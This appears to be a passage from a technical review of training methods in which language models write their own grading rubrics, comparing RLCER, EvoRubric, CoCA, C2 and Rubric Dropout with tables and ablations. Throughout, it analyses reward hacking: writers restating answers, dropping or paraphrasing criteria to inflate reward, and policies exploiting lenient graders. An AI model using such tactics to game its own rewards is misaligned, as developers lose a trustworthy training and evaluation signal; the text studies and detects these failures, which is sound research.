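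A criterion that restates the answer would easily pass the filter. One problem in the paper is to count the years between 2013 and 10000 that consist of four consecutive digits in any order, and the answer is 149. The criterion "Concludes that there are 149 such years" would have a correlation of 1 with correctness, but it would duplicate the reward for being correct without measuring the reasoning. The writer doesn't see the correct answer, but it sees a rollout. If it copied that rollout's answer into a criterion, the criterion would pass whenever the rollout was right and some others in the group were wrong.

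Li and colleagues' EvoLM shows that writers do learn something like this. For a question about the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, its trained writer put 80% of the weight on a criterion that contained the answer, 144. Li and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a small grader can look for a number more reliably than it can check a proof. But it would defeat the purpose of a method meant to improve reasoning.

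There is some evidence that RLCER's writer didn't rely on this trick. If most of its criteria had restated the answer, the reasoner's score on them should have risen along with its accuracy, but the score fell. The prompt also steers the writer towards criteria about the process. In the paper's example, one criterion is whether the solution rules out redundant cases early, and another penalises listing cases by hand instead of using a formula.

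A criterion can also predict correct answers without describing what makes them correct. Easy routes to a solution tend to be short, so "Reaches the answer without changing approach" might pass. Rewarding it could discourage the reasoner from abandoning a bad approach. RLCER has a partial safeguard that a fixed rubric lacks. If the reasoner learns to add an empty sentence claiming to have checked its work, wrong rollouts will soon contain that sentence too. A criterion that rewards the sentence will then no longer correlate with correct answers and will stop counting, whereas a fixed rubric would keep rewarding it.

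*SkillCoach* (2026), which writes rubrics for how agents use their skills, checks rubric quality by comparing the rubrics with human descriptions of the right process on 50 test tasks. It deliberately leaves task outcomes out of this check. The rubrics' coverage of the key points in those descriptions rose from 71.6 to 83.7 as the rubrics evolved. A similar check on a sample of RLCER's criteria would show whether they describe good reasoning or only correlate with it, but it would require human work that RLCER was designed to avoid.

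Criteria that describe faults raise a separate problem, because the grader marks them as met when the fault is present. If a fault appears only in wrong rollouts, its criterion correlates negatively with correctness, and the formula as printed would discard it. A criterion for a fault more common in correct rollouts would be kept and would lower their scores. The code may reverse the sign for faults, but the paper doesn't mention this, so anyone implementing the method would need to check. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) avoids the confusion by sorting criteria into suggestions, pitfalls and bonuses. It uses GPT-5 to derive them before training by comparing correct and flawed solutions to 16,000 problems.

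### Paying for the share of criteria that count

As in EvoRubric, a reward based on shares pays one good criterion as much as ten. If the writer produces $K$ criteria, of which $K_{\text{valid}}$ count, and criterion $i$ counts with probability $q_i$, the expected reward is the average of these probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K_{\text{valid}}}{K}\right]=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i$$

This has the same form as the expected score of a self-written rubric, with the chance that a criterion counts replacing the chance that it is met. The incentive is also the same, since dropping any criterion with a below-average chance of counting raises the reward. The writer now gains by writing only criteria that are sure to pass the filter, rather than ones that are easy to meet.

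If 80% of correct rollouts and 40% of wrong ones meet a useful criterion on average, it would pass the filter 81% of the time in groups of eight with four correct. Ten such criteria would get the writer an average reward of 0.81, while a single safe criterion that always passed would get 1. Adding one useful criterion to the safe one would lower the expected reward to 0.91. Ten paraphrases of the safe criterion would also get 1, and they would multiply its weight in the reasoner's reward.

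In practice, the prompt asks for 5 to 15 criteria, which limits how few the writer produces. When Li and colleagues retrained the method, its writer produced 4.6 criteria per rubric on average, a little below that range but well above one. A longer training run might lower the number further. A designer could instead add a point for each criterion that counts and subtract one for each that doesn't, so that any criterion with a better than even chance of counting would be worth including. That reward would also need a cap and a check for paraphrased criteria.

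Other methods reward the writer for the rubric as a whole. In *Co-ReAct* (2026), the writer produces criteria for an agent's next action, and its reward depends on how closely the rubric's ranking of possible actions matches an expert ranking. A single yes-or-no criterion can only split the actions into two groups, so the writer usually needs several to reproduce a full ranking. An additional, smaller reward encourages the writer to make each criterion check one fact.

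*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains the writer to produce rubrics that score verified successes above verified failures on the same subtask. The paper rejects the simpler option of rewarding rubrics by the result of the whole task, because the writer and the solver share weights and would probably adapt to each other, inflating the scores without doing better work. To get enough successes and failures to compare, the method copies the environment's state and attempts each subtask several times. Neither method's reward would stop a criterion that restates the answer, but both remove the incentive to drop a useful criterion only because it might fail an individual test.

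### When every answer is right or every answer is wrong

The correlation is undefined if all eight rollouts are correct or all eight are wrong, because the denominator is then zero. No criterion can count, however good it is. If each rollout solves a problem independently with the same probability, the share of groups without a defined correlation depends on how hard the problem is:

| Chance of solving the problem | Groups with no defined correlation |
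|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |

RLCER therefore loses its signal as the policy masters its training problems. Judging the reasoning would add the most on these problems, because a reward for correctness can't distinguish eight correct rollouts. The criteria were meant to fill that gap, but they can do so only in groups with at least one wrong answer. The method also can't reward partial progress on problems that the policy never solves.

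The paper doesn't explain what reward the two roles receive in these groups. If the writer receives zero, even an excellent rubric goes unrewarded. Skipping the writer for such groups would avoid this problem and unnecessary calls to the grader.

### Later tests and extensions

Li and colleagues are the only other group found so far to have retrained RLCER. They used the same maths problems and a Qwen3-8B model, but trained for 500 steps instead of 1,500 and used a general 1.7B grader instead of one trained for the task. The RLCER policy averaged 66.7% on their twelve benchmarks, slightly below the policy trained with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B and 2.6 points below EvoLM. But they trained EvoLM on a much broader set of prompts, and many of the benchmarks don't test maths. They also didn't include a run trained on correctness alone, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts Sheng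 and colleagues' main claim.

Li and colleagues found that the share of criteria that were only short labels rose from 15.3% to 28.1% over RLCER training, and that the criteria became no more specific. They take this as a sign that RLCER doesn't improve its rubrics. But when the 1.7B grader used those rubrics to pick the better of several answers, it scored 45.0% on RewardBench 2 and 49.2% on JudgeBench, a similar benchmark. With rubrics from the untrained model, it scored 26.2% and 36.6%, and with EvoLM's more detailed criteria, 46.0% and 44.4%. Rewarding criteria for predicting correct answers in maths seems to have made them better at separating good answers from bad ones in other fields too, even though they look vaguer.

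Chen and colleagues also list RLCER in their comparison, but its scores on all eight benchmarks are identical to those Li and colleagues reported, so they probably come from the same run. Their criticism of fixed update schedules applies to RLCER as well as to EvoLM. Their own method doesn't train the policy on groups of answers whose rewards barely differ. If the answers in such a group vary, the method attributes the similar rewards to the rubric and saves the group for training the rubric writer. If the answers are nearly identical, it discards the group. When Chen and colleagues kept all the groups in the policy's training, the average score fell from 73.0 to 70.8. They didn't test this change on RLCER.

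*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) also combines an outcome reward with criteria for the reasoning, for questions about sound recordings. At each step, its grader proposes refined criteria based on the current rollouts, removes criteria that don't distinguish between those rollouts, and adjusts the weights of the rest.

RLCER's training used only problems whose answers a program could check, and Sheng and colleagues leave open whether the approach works on other problems. Guan and colleagues extend part of it to open-ended prompts. One model still learns both to answer and to write criteria, but there is no correct answer for the criteria to correlate with.

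## Screening criteria when there is no correct answer

No program can check an answer to "I am a diabetic on insulin. How do I store it?", so a developer can't use RLCER's test, which relies on correct answers. Guan and colleagues built EvoRubric for prompts like this one. They released it in May 2026 and later revised it, and the figures here come from the revised version. EvoRubric checks whether a frozen model accepts each criterion as valid, whether the criterion distinguishes between the current answers, and whether the rubric agrees with other rubrics written for the same prompt.

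### The checks on one prompt

For each prompt, the policy (Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B) samples eight answers, then reads them and writes four candidate rubrics. Its input also includes a fixed base rubric, which the model wrote before training, and up to ten criteria stored from earlier visits to the prompt. The policy must identify differences between the answers that these existing criteria miss.

The base rubric for the insulin question covers refrigeration, a general 28-day limit after opening, freezing and heat, and sunlight. One sampled answer added that insulin degludec, a long-acting type, keeps for up to 56 days at room temperature. Another explained how to store a pen that is already in use. The policy then used the sampled answers to write four new criteria. One useful criterion gives credit for stating storage times for different types of insulin instead of a single 28-day rule. Another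 gives credit for telling the user to consult the package insert, a pharmacist or a healthcare provider. Guan and colleagues present this one as a useful addition, but it is the closest of the four to a trivial criterion, because both of the answers they quote already refer to the manufacturer's instructions.

The validity check comes first. A frozen copy of the starting model, which Guan and colleagues call the Meta-Verifier, reads each criterion and accepts or rejects it. For medical prompts it has six grounds for rejection:

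- the criterion contradicts medical guidance;
- nobody could verify it;
- it repeats a base criterion;
- it gives generic advice that fits almost any medical question;
- it rewards length;
- it demands an irrelevant format.

The instructions call for rejecting generic advice, such as "consult a doctor," unless it is critical to the prompt. The criterion about storage times should pass. The one about the package insert could pass or fail, because storage rules differ between products.

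Next, a frozen grader, GPT-OSS-120B, marks all eight answers on each criterion that passed. A criterion separates the answers if they don't all get the same verdict. For example, if three of the eight answers give storage times by type and all eight mention the package insert, only the criterion about storage times separates them.

The last check compares whole rubrics. If $\mathbf v_m$ lists the eight answers' scores on rubric $m$, and $\bar{\mathbf v}_{-m}$ lists their average scores on the other rubrics, the agreement is

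$$\rho_m=\mathrm{corr}(\mathbf v_m,\bar{\mathbf v}_{-m})$$

This comparison excludes rubrics that give every answer the same score. The package-insert criterion adds the same amount to every answer's score, so it doesn't affect the correlation. The storage-times criterion raises the correlation if the other rubrics also give higher scores to the three answers that meet it.

Before the penalties for format and size, the writer's reward comes to

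$$R=V\,(1+D+\rho^{+})$$

where $V$ is the share of proposed criteria that pass the validity check, $D$ is the share of those that separate the answers, and $\rho^{+}$ is the agreement, or zero if the agreement is negative. With an agreement of 0.8, the two criteria would earn the writer these rewards:

| Rubric | $V$ | $D$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage times only | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Both, and both pass the validity check | 1 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
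| Both, but the check rejects the package insert | 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Package insert only, and it passes | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Package insert only, and it fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the trivial criterion lowers the writer's reward by 0.5 even if the validity check misses it, and by 1.4 if the check catches it. A rubric containing only this criterion can still earn 1.0, but GRPO compares the four rubrics for a prompt, so training would discourage it as long as the others scored higher. The answers form a separate group, so a high score for an answer never reinforces a rubric.

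### What counts towards the answer's reward

A rubric can score the current answers only if it gives them different scores and its agreement is above 0.2. The criteria from the qualifying rubric with the highest agreement go into the stored pool. The pool holds at most ten criteria per prompt and drops the oldest when it is full. It also drops saturated criteria, including any that describe a fault all eight answers avoid. If the package-insert criterion reached the pool, it would be dropped as soon as every answer mentioned the insert. The storage-times criterion would stay until the policy learned to give the times reliably.

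The reward for an answer $y$, before a penalty for excessive length, is

$$R(y)=S_{\text{base}}(y)+\tfrac12 S_{\text{stored}}(y)+\tfrac12 S_{\text{new}}(y)$$

Each score lies between −1 and 1, so the base rubric always counts for as much as the stored and new criteria combined, and the policy can't weaken it during training. A model also wrote the base rubric, but it did so before easy criteria could raise its reward. EvoRubric scored 44.64 on HealthBench with expert-written base rubrics and 45.13 with its own, a difference smaller than the usual variation between training runs.

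### Results and ablations

Guan and colleagues trained separate policies for medicine, writing and science, using 3,000 prompts for each. They compared EvoRubric with training on the base rubrics alone, and with a version in which a separate, untrained Qwen3-8B wrote new criteria during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the final answers. These are averages over three training runs with Qwen3-8B:

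| Benchmark | Untrained policy | Fixed rubrics | Separate 8B writer | EvoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 34.19 | 38.89 | 39.53 | 45.13 |
| LLMEval-Med | 49.25 | 52.95 | 51.73 | 53.75 |
| WritingBench | 60.99 | 65.06 | 65.98 | 67.59 |
| Creative Writing | 41.05 | 41.78 | 42.36 | 45.91 |
| ResearchQA | 56.04 | 65.83 | 66.34 | 69.02 |
| Average | 48.30 | 52.90 | 53.19 | 56.28 |

EvoRubric came first on all five benchmarks, and did so again with Qwen3-14B, averaging 61.13 against 59.07 for the next best method. Its lead on LLMEval-Med is only 0.80 points, about as large as the variation between its runs.

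The ablations, all on medical prompts with the 8B model, show which parts matter:

| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45.13 | 53.75 |
| No stored pool | 42.26 | 52.41 |
| No validity check | 43.13 | 47.81 |
| Writer gets no reward | 41.58 | 49.93 |
| No reward for agreement | 40.80 | 50.16 |
| No reward for separating answers | 38.92 | 51.11 |

Without the reward for separating answers, the HealthBench score was almost the same as with fixed rubrics (38.89). The gain from letting the policy write criteria disappeared, even though the validity check and the reward for agreement were still in place. Valid criteria on which the rubrics agree are evidently not enough if the answers already meet them.

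Removing the validity check lowered the HealthBench score less, but it lowered the LLMEval-Med score to 47.81, below that of the untrained policy. A developer who tested only on HealthBench would have seen a modest drop and could have removed the check to save computation.

### What people found in the stored pools

Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics examined the stored criteria for 20 prompts at the end of each of the four epochs (passes through the training data). They decided by majority vote whether each criterion was valid. At the end of training, they found these problems in the 8B model's pools:

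| Problem | With the check (157 criteria) | Without it (192 criteria) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual conflict | 4 | 30 |
| Repeats a base criterion | 2 | 15 |
| Irrelevant style demand | 2 | 10 |
| Rewards length | 0 | 10 |
| Can't be measured | 0 | 5 |
| Trivial | 0 | 5 |
| All invalid criteria | 8 (5.10%) | 75 (39.06%) |

The check clearly keeps out bad criteria, but most of these had factual errors and few were trivial. Even without the check, only 5 of the 192 criteria were trivial, so the fall to zero could be chance. Trivial criteria were probably rare because the writer's reward didn't depend on high scores and because the pool drops saturated criteria, but the audit can't separate these explanations. Guan and colleagues report no audit of the version without the reward for separating answers, where trivial criteria would have been most likely to build up.

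The share of invalid criteria also rose throughout training:

| Version | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B with the check | 1.08% | 2.01% | 4.52% | 5.10% |
| 14B with the check | 1.20% | 1.57% | 4.12% | 4.32% |
| 8B without the check | 12.08% | 24.24% | 33.12% | 39.06% |

With the check, the final rate is low but nearly five times the rate after the first epoch. Invalid criteria that pass the check can stay in the pool, which may explain part of the rise. The writer may also be learning which flaws the frozen model misses, since passing the check raises its reward. Training lasted only four epochs, or fewer than 190 steps, so the results don't show where the rate would level off.

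The frozen 8B model agreed with the annotators on 78.5% of its verdicts, and the 14B model on 81.2%. Only 5% of the criteria in the pools are invalid, which seems low given an error rate of about one in five. Many of the errors may have been rejections of valid criteria, and other steps also remove criteria before they reach the pool, but Guan and colleagues don't give a breakdown.

The pools also became more repetitive. Of the 157 criteria in the final 8B pools, 118 (75%) were valid and covered a distinct point that the base rubric missed, down from 89% after the first epoch. Another 31 were valid but repeated a point already covered. EvoRubric checks new criteria against the pool only for identical wording, so a paraphrase can get in and give the same point extra weight.

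### Where separation and agreement fail

The separation test often lets nearly trivial criteria through, because a criterion passes if a single careless answer fails to meet it. If each answer has a 95% chance of meeting a criterion, the criterion separates the group 34% of the time. At 90%, it does so 57% of the time. When it does, the writer receives the same reward as for a criterion that splits the answers evenly. That one careless answer can also keep the criterion in the pool for another visit.

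A criterion can also distinguish answers by an irrelevant detail, such as whether they give temperatures in Fahrenheit as well as Celsius. The validity check might reject this criterion as a style demand. The reward for agreement between rubrics may not help, because longer answers tend to include more details of every kind. Four rubrics that each reward a different inessential detail can all rank the longest answer first and therefore agree closely.

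Rubrics from the same model can also agree because they share a mistake. Suppose three of the eight insulin answers correctly say that degludec keeps for 56 days, and the other five apply the 28-day limit to every type. Three of the four rubrics reward the 28-day limit, and the fourth rewards the correct answer. Each mistaken rubric then has a correlation of 1 with the average of the others, and the correct rubric has a correlation of −1. The writer gets the full agreement reward for each mistaken rubric and none for the correct one. EvoRubric would also leave the correct rubric out of the answers' reward, because its agreement is below 0.2. The frozen verifier might catch the error, but it started with the same knowledge as the writer. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness.

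*EvoRubrics* also rewards its writer for staying close to rubrics prepared in advance, which is meant to keep the writer from drifting towards arbitrary criteria. That gives the writer a reference outside its own samples, as long as the prepared rubrics are good. A fully self-supervised version removes this reward and keeps the rewards for separating answers and for diversity.

### Would an outside writer do better?

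Guan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write the new criteria, following DR Tulu's approach. The policy was still Qwen3-8B:

| Who writes the new criteria | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, untrained Qwen3-8B | 39.53 | 51.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.25 | 52.92 |
| The policy itself (EvoRubric) | 45.13 | 53.75 |

Criteria from a stronger outside model worked better than criteria from a weak one, but the policy's own criteria worked better still. EvoRubric's lead may come partly from its screening, and not only from who wrote the criteria, because DR Tulu's approach has no validity check and no reward for agreement. No run combined GPT-4.1 with the full set of checks.

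The ablations suggest that training the writer matters. When EvoRubric kept all its screening but stopped rewarding the writer, it scored below GPT-4.1 on both benchmarks, so screening alone did not make the 8B writer as good as GPT-4.1. Adding training made it better than GPT-4.1. On 100 prompts with identical answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the trained writer's rubrics to the untrained 8B writer's in 72% of cases.

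The advantage over GPT-4.1 was less clear to human annotators, who compared final answers to 50 medical prompts without knowing which policy had written them. They preferred EvoRubric's answer overall on 24 prompts and the GPT-4.1 version's on 19, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They favored EvoRubric more often for concision (34 to 7) and relevance (31 to 6), but less often for completeness (18 to 23). Factual accuracy was about even (21 to 22).

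These results weaken the case for a separate writer as a defence against easy criteria. Neither GPT-4.1 nor EvoRubric's writer is rewarded when the answers score well, so a developer doesn't need two sets of weights, as in Code-A1, just to guard against easy criteria. An outside writer still makes sense when it has more knowledge than the policy, or when the developer has no reliable way to reward a writer. GPT-4.1's criteria cost about $186 per training run, which is a minor obstacle at this scale.

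Rubrics from an outside writer also need checking. *RubricArmor* shows that a rubric written directly by a language model can leave out an essential requirement, so that a poor answer gets full marks. In one of its examples, the rubric checks only whether the answer names the right capital, so an answer that also contains a factual error loses no marks. The writer had no incentive to be lenient but failed to anticipate the error.

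### Tightening criteria that have become too easy

Removing a saturated criterion can let the policy return to the behavior that the criterion corrected. Once the pool drops the storage-times criterion, for example, only the base rubric stops the policy from going back to a single 28-day rule. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents CoCA, a method that makes saturated criteria stricter instead of removing them.

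CoCA starts from a rubric prepared in advance. For each prompt, the policy writes four answers without seeing the rubric and four with the rubric in view. A fixed grader, DeepSeek-V3.2, checks all eight, and the two pass rates decide what happens to each criterion:

| State | Answers without the rubric | Answers with the rubric | What CoCA does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | all pass | all pass | makes it stricter |
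| Too hard | none pass | none pass | makes it easier |
| Learnable | none pass | some or all pass | keeps it and trains on the difference |
| Discriminative | some pass | any result | keeps it |
| Regressive | all pass | some or all fail | keeps it |

An answer passes a criterion that describes a fault by avoiding that fault. DeepSeek-V3.2 also rewrites the criteria. It changes only the wording and must keep each criterion's purpose and weight. In one example, a user asks how often to screen for a treatment's side effects. All the answers recommend screening, so the model tightens that criterion to require an explicit recommendation to repeat it. No answer asks where the user's clinician is located, so the model loosens that criterion to accept an acknowledgement that guidelines differ by region. The grader then marks the same answers again on the rewritten criteria.

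CoCA also trains the policy to answer without the rubric. If an answer written with the rubric meets every learnable criterion and beats the best answer written without it, the policy learns to make its unaided answers more like the one written with the rubric.

Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 66.41 with CoCA, compared with 63.98 for ordinary training on fixed rubrics. The effect of the rewriting alone is harder to pin down:

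| Version | HealthBench-Hard | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubrics, four answers per prompt | 41.88 | 49.93 |
| Fixed rubrics, eight answers per prompt | 45.51 | 50.37 |
| Rewriting only | 46.30 | 48.73 |
| Everything except rewriting | 43.11 | 50.97 |
| Full method | 46.86 | 52.77 |

Rewriting on its own added 4.42 points on HealthBench-Hard, the most difficult part of HealthBench, but fixed rubrics came within a point of the same score when the policy sampled eight answers per prompt. On LLMEval-Med, rewriting alone did worse than fixed rubrics. The best evidence for rewriting comes from removing it from the full method, which lowered the score by 3.75 points on HealthBench-Hard and 1.80 on LLMEval-Med. The full method took about 51 hours for 500 steps, compared with 25 for fixed rubrics.

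Rewriting often fails to produce a useful criterion. With Qwen3-8B, only 13.7% of rewritten criteria separated the answers. Yet rewards now varied in 42% of the groups where every answer had received the same reward, and the share of all groups with varied rewards rose from 74.8% to 85.3%. This is because a HealthBench rubric has about eleven criteria, and only one has to separate the answers to break a tie.

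When only one criterion separates the answers in a group, it decides every answer's advantage, however little it is worth. Restoring variation to a group therefore helps only if the new distinction reflects quality. Zhang and colleagues warn that in methods that add criteria, such differences can come from length or format. They used another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, to check whether 200 rewrites from each of three datasets preserved the original purpose, and 94% to 98% passed. They did not have people repeat the check.

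CoCA sometimes makes a criterion easier, but it has safeguards against the reward hacking these methods try to prevent. The rewriter gets no reward for high scores, and it relaxes a criterion only when all eight answers have failed it. The original rubric returns the next time the prompt comes up, so relaxed versions can't accumulate. A developer who let the policy rewrite criteria would need to preserve all of these conditions.

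*RARE* (2026) replaces saturated criteria with new ones based on differences between the current answers, then scores the same answers again before updating the policy. The other criteria and their scores stay the same. A new criterion can capture a distinction that no stricter wording of the old one would, but replacement drops the old requirement, which CoCA keeps.

### Teaching the grader to set a rubric aside

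All these methods try to improve the rubric before the grader uses it. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) instead trains the grader to recognise and ignore bad rubrics. The grader sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one.

A self-written rubric can make a grader more or less accurate. On 300 hard pairs, a Qwen3-8B grader chose correctly 61.0% of the time without a rubric. Its accuracy rose to 74.7% with self-written rubrics that GPT-5 had rated as good and fell to 49.3%, no better than guessing, with poor ones. With rubrics picked at random it was 62.4%, so on average the rubrics barely helped.

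To train the grader, Kawabata and Sugawara need pairs of answers labelled with the better one, but no labelled rubrics. The untrained model writes 16 rubrics for each pair, and they measure how each one shifts its judgement. If $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the better answer, its margin is

$$m=\log p-\log(1-p)$$

A rubric counts as helpful if it makes the margin positive and higher than it was without a rubric, and as misleading if it makes the margin negative and lower. Suppose the model gives the better answer a 60% chance without a rubric. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the margin shrinks but stays positive. The most helpful rubric and the most misleading one are kept for each pair.

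The rubric writer is trained to produce rubrics like the helpful ones. The grader is trained to choose the better answer and to label the rubric as helpful or misleading. When the grader later labels a rubric misleading, the system discards the choice made with that rubric and has the grader compare the answers again without it.

Average accuracy on four benchmarks of paired or multiple answers was as follows:

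| Grader | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without rubrics | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| Same grader, self-written rubrics | 52.8 | 75.6 |
| Same grader, rubrics from a 32B model | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| C2 | 58.3 | 78.5 |

With Qwen3-8B, C2 matched rubrics from a model four times as large. With Tulu3-8B, a weaker open model, C2 gained 3.3 points but stayed far behind the larger model's rubrics. The fallback helped most when most rubrics were bad. As the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen3-8B grader fell from 73% to 52%, while C2 fell only from 76% to 70%. When most rubrics were good, the Tulu3-8B version of C2 did slightly worse than the ordinary Tulu3-8B grader, perhaps because it rejected useful rubrics.

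The trained grader mattered slightly more than the trained writer. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on three of the benchmarks fell from 83.5 to 81.2 without the trained grader and to 82.0 without the trained writer. The drawback of C2 is that it takes about 2.4 times as long per judgement.

Training the writer also changed the kinds of mistakes it made. Kawabata and Sugawara labelled 80 rubrics from the untrained model and 80 from the trained writer, without knowing which was which. Vague rubrics fell from 33.8% to 5.0%, but rubrics that demanded more than the prompt did rose from 12.5% to 18.8%. They attribute the rise to training the writer to tell answers apart. Li and colleagues saw a similar shift towards specific criteria in EvoLM, which rewards rubrics for ranking pairs correctly. Criteria that were only short labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, while criteria naming a specific expected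 value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. Rewarding a writer for telling answers apart makes vague criteria less common, leaving demands that the prompt didn't make as the more likely fault.

C2 offers less protection against trivial criteria than against misleading ones. A rubric that both answers fully meet should barely change the margin between them, so it would rarely be among the strongest examples of a helpful or misleading rubric, and the grader would seldom be trained on one. This may do little harm when the grader compares two answers, because it can still choose on other grounds. It matters more when each of a policy's answers gets its own score, as in Think-with-Rubrics. Setting a trivial rubric aside would leave the answer without a score, so the developer would need another way to grade it, such as a fixed base rubric.

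## How to tell whether the criteria have become too easy

The score that a policy earns on its own rubric depends on the answer, the rubric and the grader. When the score rises, the answers may have improved, the criteria may have become easier, or the policy may have learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. A developer can tell these causes apart by changing one of the three while keeping the other two fixed. The developer can use a few quick measurements during training to decide when these comparisons are needed.

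### What to log during training

Suppose a developer logs four numbers on the same held-out prompts throughout a run. In this invented example, the policy writes a separate rubric for each of its eight answers to a prompt, as in Think-with-Rubrics. The outside score comes from physicians' rubrics that are not used in the reward.

| Measurement | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Score on self-written rubrics | 0.70 | 0.95 |
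| Score on outside rubrics | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Criteria per rubric | 10 | 10 |
| Share of criteria that all eight answers meet | 20% | 72% |

The rise from 0.70 to 0.95 is weak evidence by itself that the criteria have become too easy. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments by Yang and colleagues, the rubrics came from a public dataset and never changed, yet the training grader gave the policy's answers an average score of 98% late in training.

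The number of criteria stays at ten even if the policy replaces hard criteria with easy ones or with paraphrases of other criteria. Yang and colleagues use a small model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, then group criteria with similar wording. One of their 16-criterion rubrics, about a childhood elbow injury, had only five groups. A developer could log the number of groups alongside the number of criteria.

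The share of saturated criteria rises steeply as criteria get easier to meet. When every answer has its own rubric, measuring this share requires the grader to check all eight answers against all eight rubrics. That is 64 comparisons per prompt instead of eight, but checking a hundred prompts every 50 steps should be enough.

A high share can also come from a policy that has learned to meet demanding criteria, or from a lenient grader. Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible graders with a panel of three stronger models. When Qwen3-30B-A3B graded medical answers, 37% of all its verdicts were passes that most of the panel rejected, so almost any rubric would look saturated with a grader this lenient.

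The growth of the gap between the self-written and outside scores is more informative than its size, because some gap is normal if the policy can read its own rubric but not the outside one. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed an untrained model the rubric for each medical prompt, its score rose from 0.25 to 0.75. In the invented run, the gap grew from 0.08 to 0.29.

### Grader error or a gap in the rubric

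A growing gap could mean that the grader increasingly accepts answers that don't meet the criteria. To test this, a stronger model can grade the same answers on the same rubrics. If the stronger model scored the late answers in the invented run at 0.93 instead of 0.95, grader error would explain little of the rise.

Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject. On science prompts, it rose from 63% to 75% with GPT-4o-mini as grader. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better grader, it stayed between 19% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Medical prompts showed the same pattern. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria that the whole panel rejected, but both graders made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions.

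The panel is not a perfect reference either. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with medical experts' verdicts, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. That difference is smaller than you might expect from the exploitation rates.

A gap in the rubric is a different problem, because the grader applies every criterion correctly and the answer is still poor. To test for it, strong judges must compare answers twice, once with the rubric and once without. When GPT-OSS-120B was the training grader, judges using the medical rubrics preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without them preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%.

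These rubrics came from the same public dataset that Yang and colleagues used, and the policy did not help write them. The trained policy met only 42.7% of their criteria by weight, so they were far from trivial. A rubric can therefore be hard to satisfy and still reward worse answers. Trivial criteria in a self-written rubric are an extreme case of the same problem, so using a stronger grader won't reveal them either.

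### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Three strong models are expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no grader. They call it the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view, and they then measure how likely the policy would have been to write those answers without it:

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\left[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(y)-\ell_{\text{rubric}}(y)\right]$$

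Here $\ell_{\text{prompt}}(y)$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $y$ when the policy sees only the prompt, and $\ell_{\text{rubric}}(y)$ is the same average when it also sees the rubric. The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The two peaked within 100 steps of each other, while the training grader's score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training.

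The formula suggests that this signal, $\Delta$, would be misleading if it were computed with self-written rubrics, although nobody appears to have tested this. Seeing a trivial criterion such as "Replies in the user's language" hardly changes what a policy writes. As the policy's rubrics became trivial, $\Delta$ would therefore approach zero, which would look like progress. Mahmoud and colleagues avoided this problem because their rubrics were fixed. They also checked that answers written with the rubric in view stayed good throughout training. A policy that writes its own rubrics would need fixed rubrics from an outside source for this measurement.

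### Hiding some of the criteria

Yang and colleagues, who tracked the gap between a training grader and a stronger one, also tested Rubric Dropout, a remedy for policies that learn to exploit fixed criteria. At each step, it leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, keeps at least three, and grades every answer in a group on the same remaining criteria. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only on steps that include that criterion.

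Hiding half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. In medicine, the best score at any point in training hardly changed, so the benefit was mainly a slower decline. The medical result may also be due to chance, because when Yang and colleagues ran one 4B medical setting twice, the two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The gain in science is too large to dismiss for the same reason.

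Dropout, which leaves out criteria at random, would not discourage a policy from writing easy criteria. If the criteria have equal weights and are equally likely to be left out, the expected score is the same as on the full rubric, so ten trivial criteria would earn as much on average with dropout as without it.

### Early and late rubrics on the same answers

The most direct test of whether the criteria have become easier is to grade the same answers with rubrics from an early and a late checkpoint, keeping the grader and prompts the same. If the rubric writer normally reads the current answers first, as in EvoRubric, both checkpoints should read the same set of answers.

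Here are the results for the invented run, with one more row of deliberately bad answers:

| Answers | Early rubrics | Late rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| From the early checkpoint | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| From the late checkpoint | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Deliberately bad | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The same early answers score 0.20 higher on the late rubrics than on the early ones. On the early rubrics, the late answers score only 0.06 higher than the early answers. Most of the rise from 0.70 to 0.95 therefore came from easier criteria.

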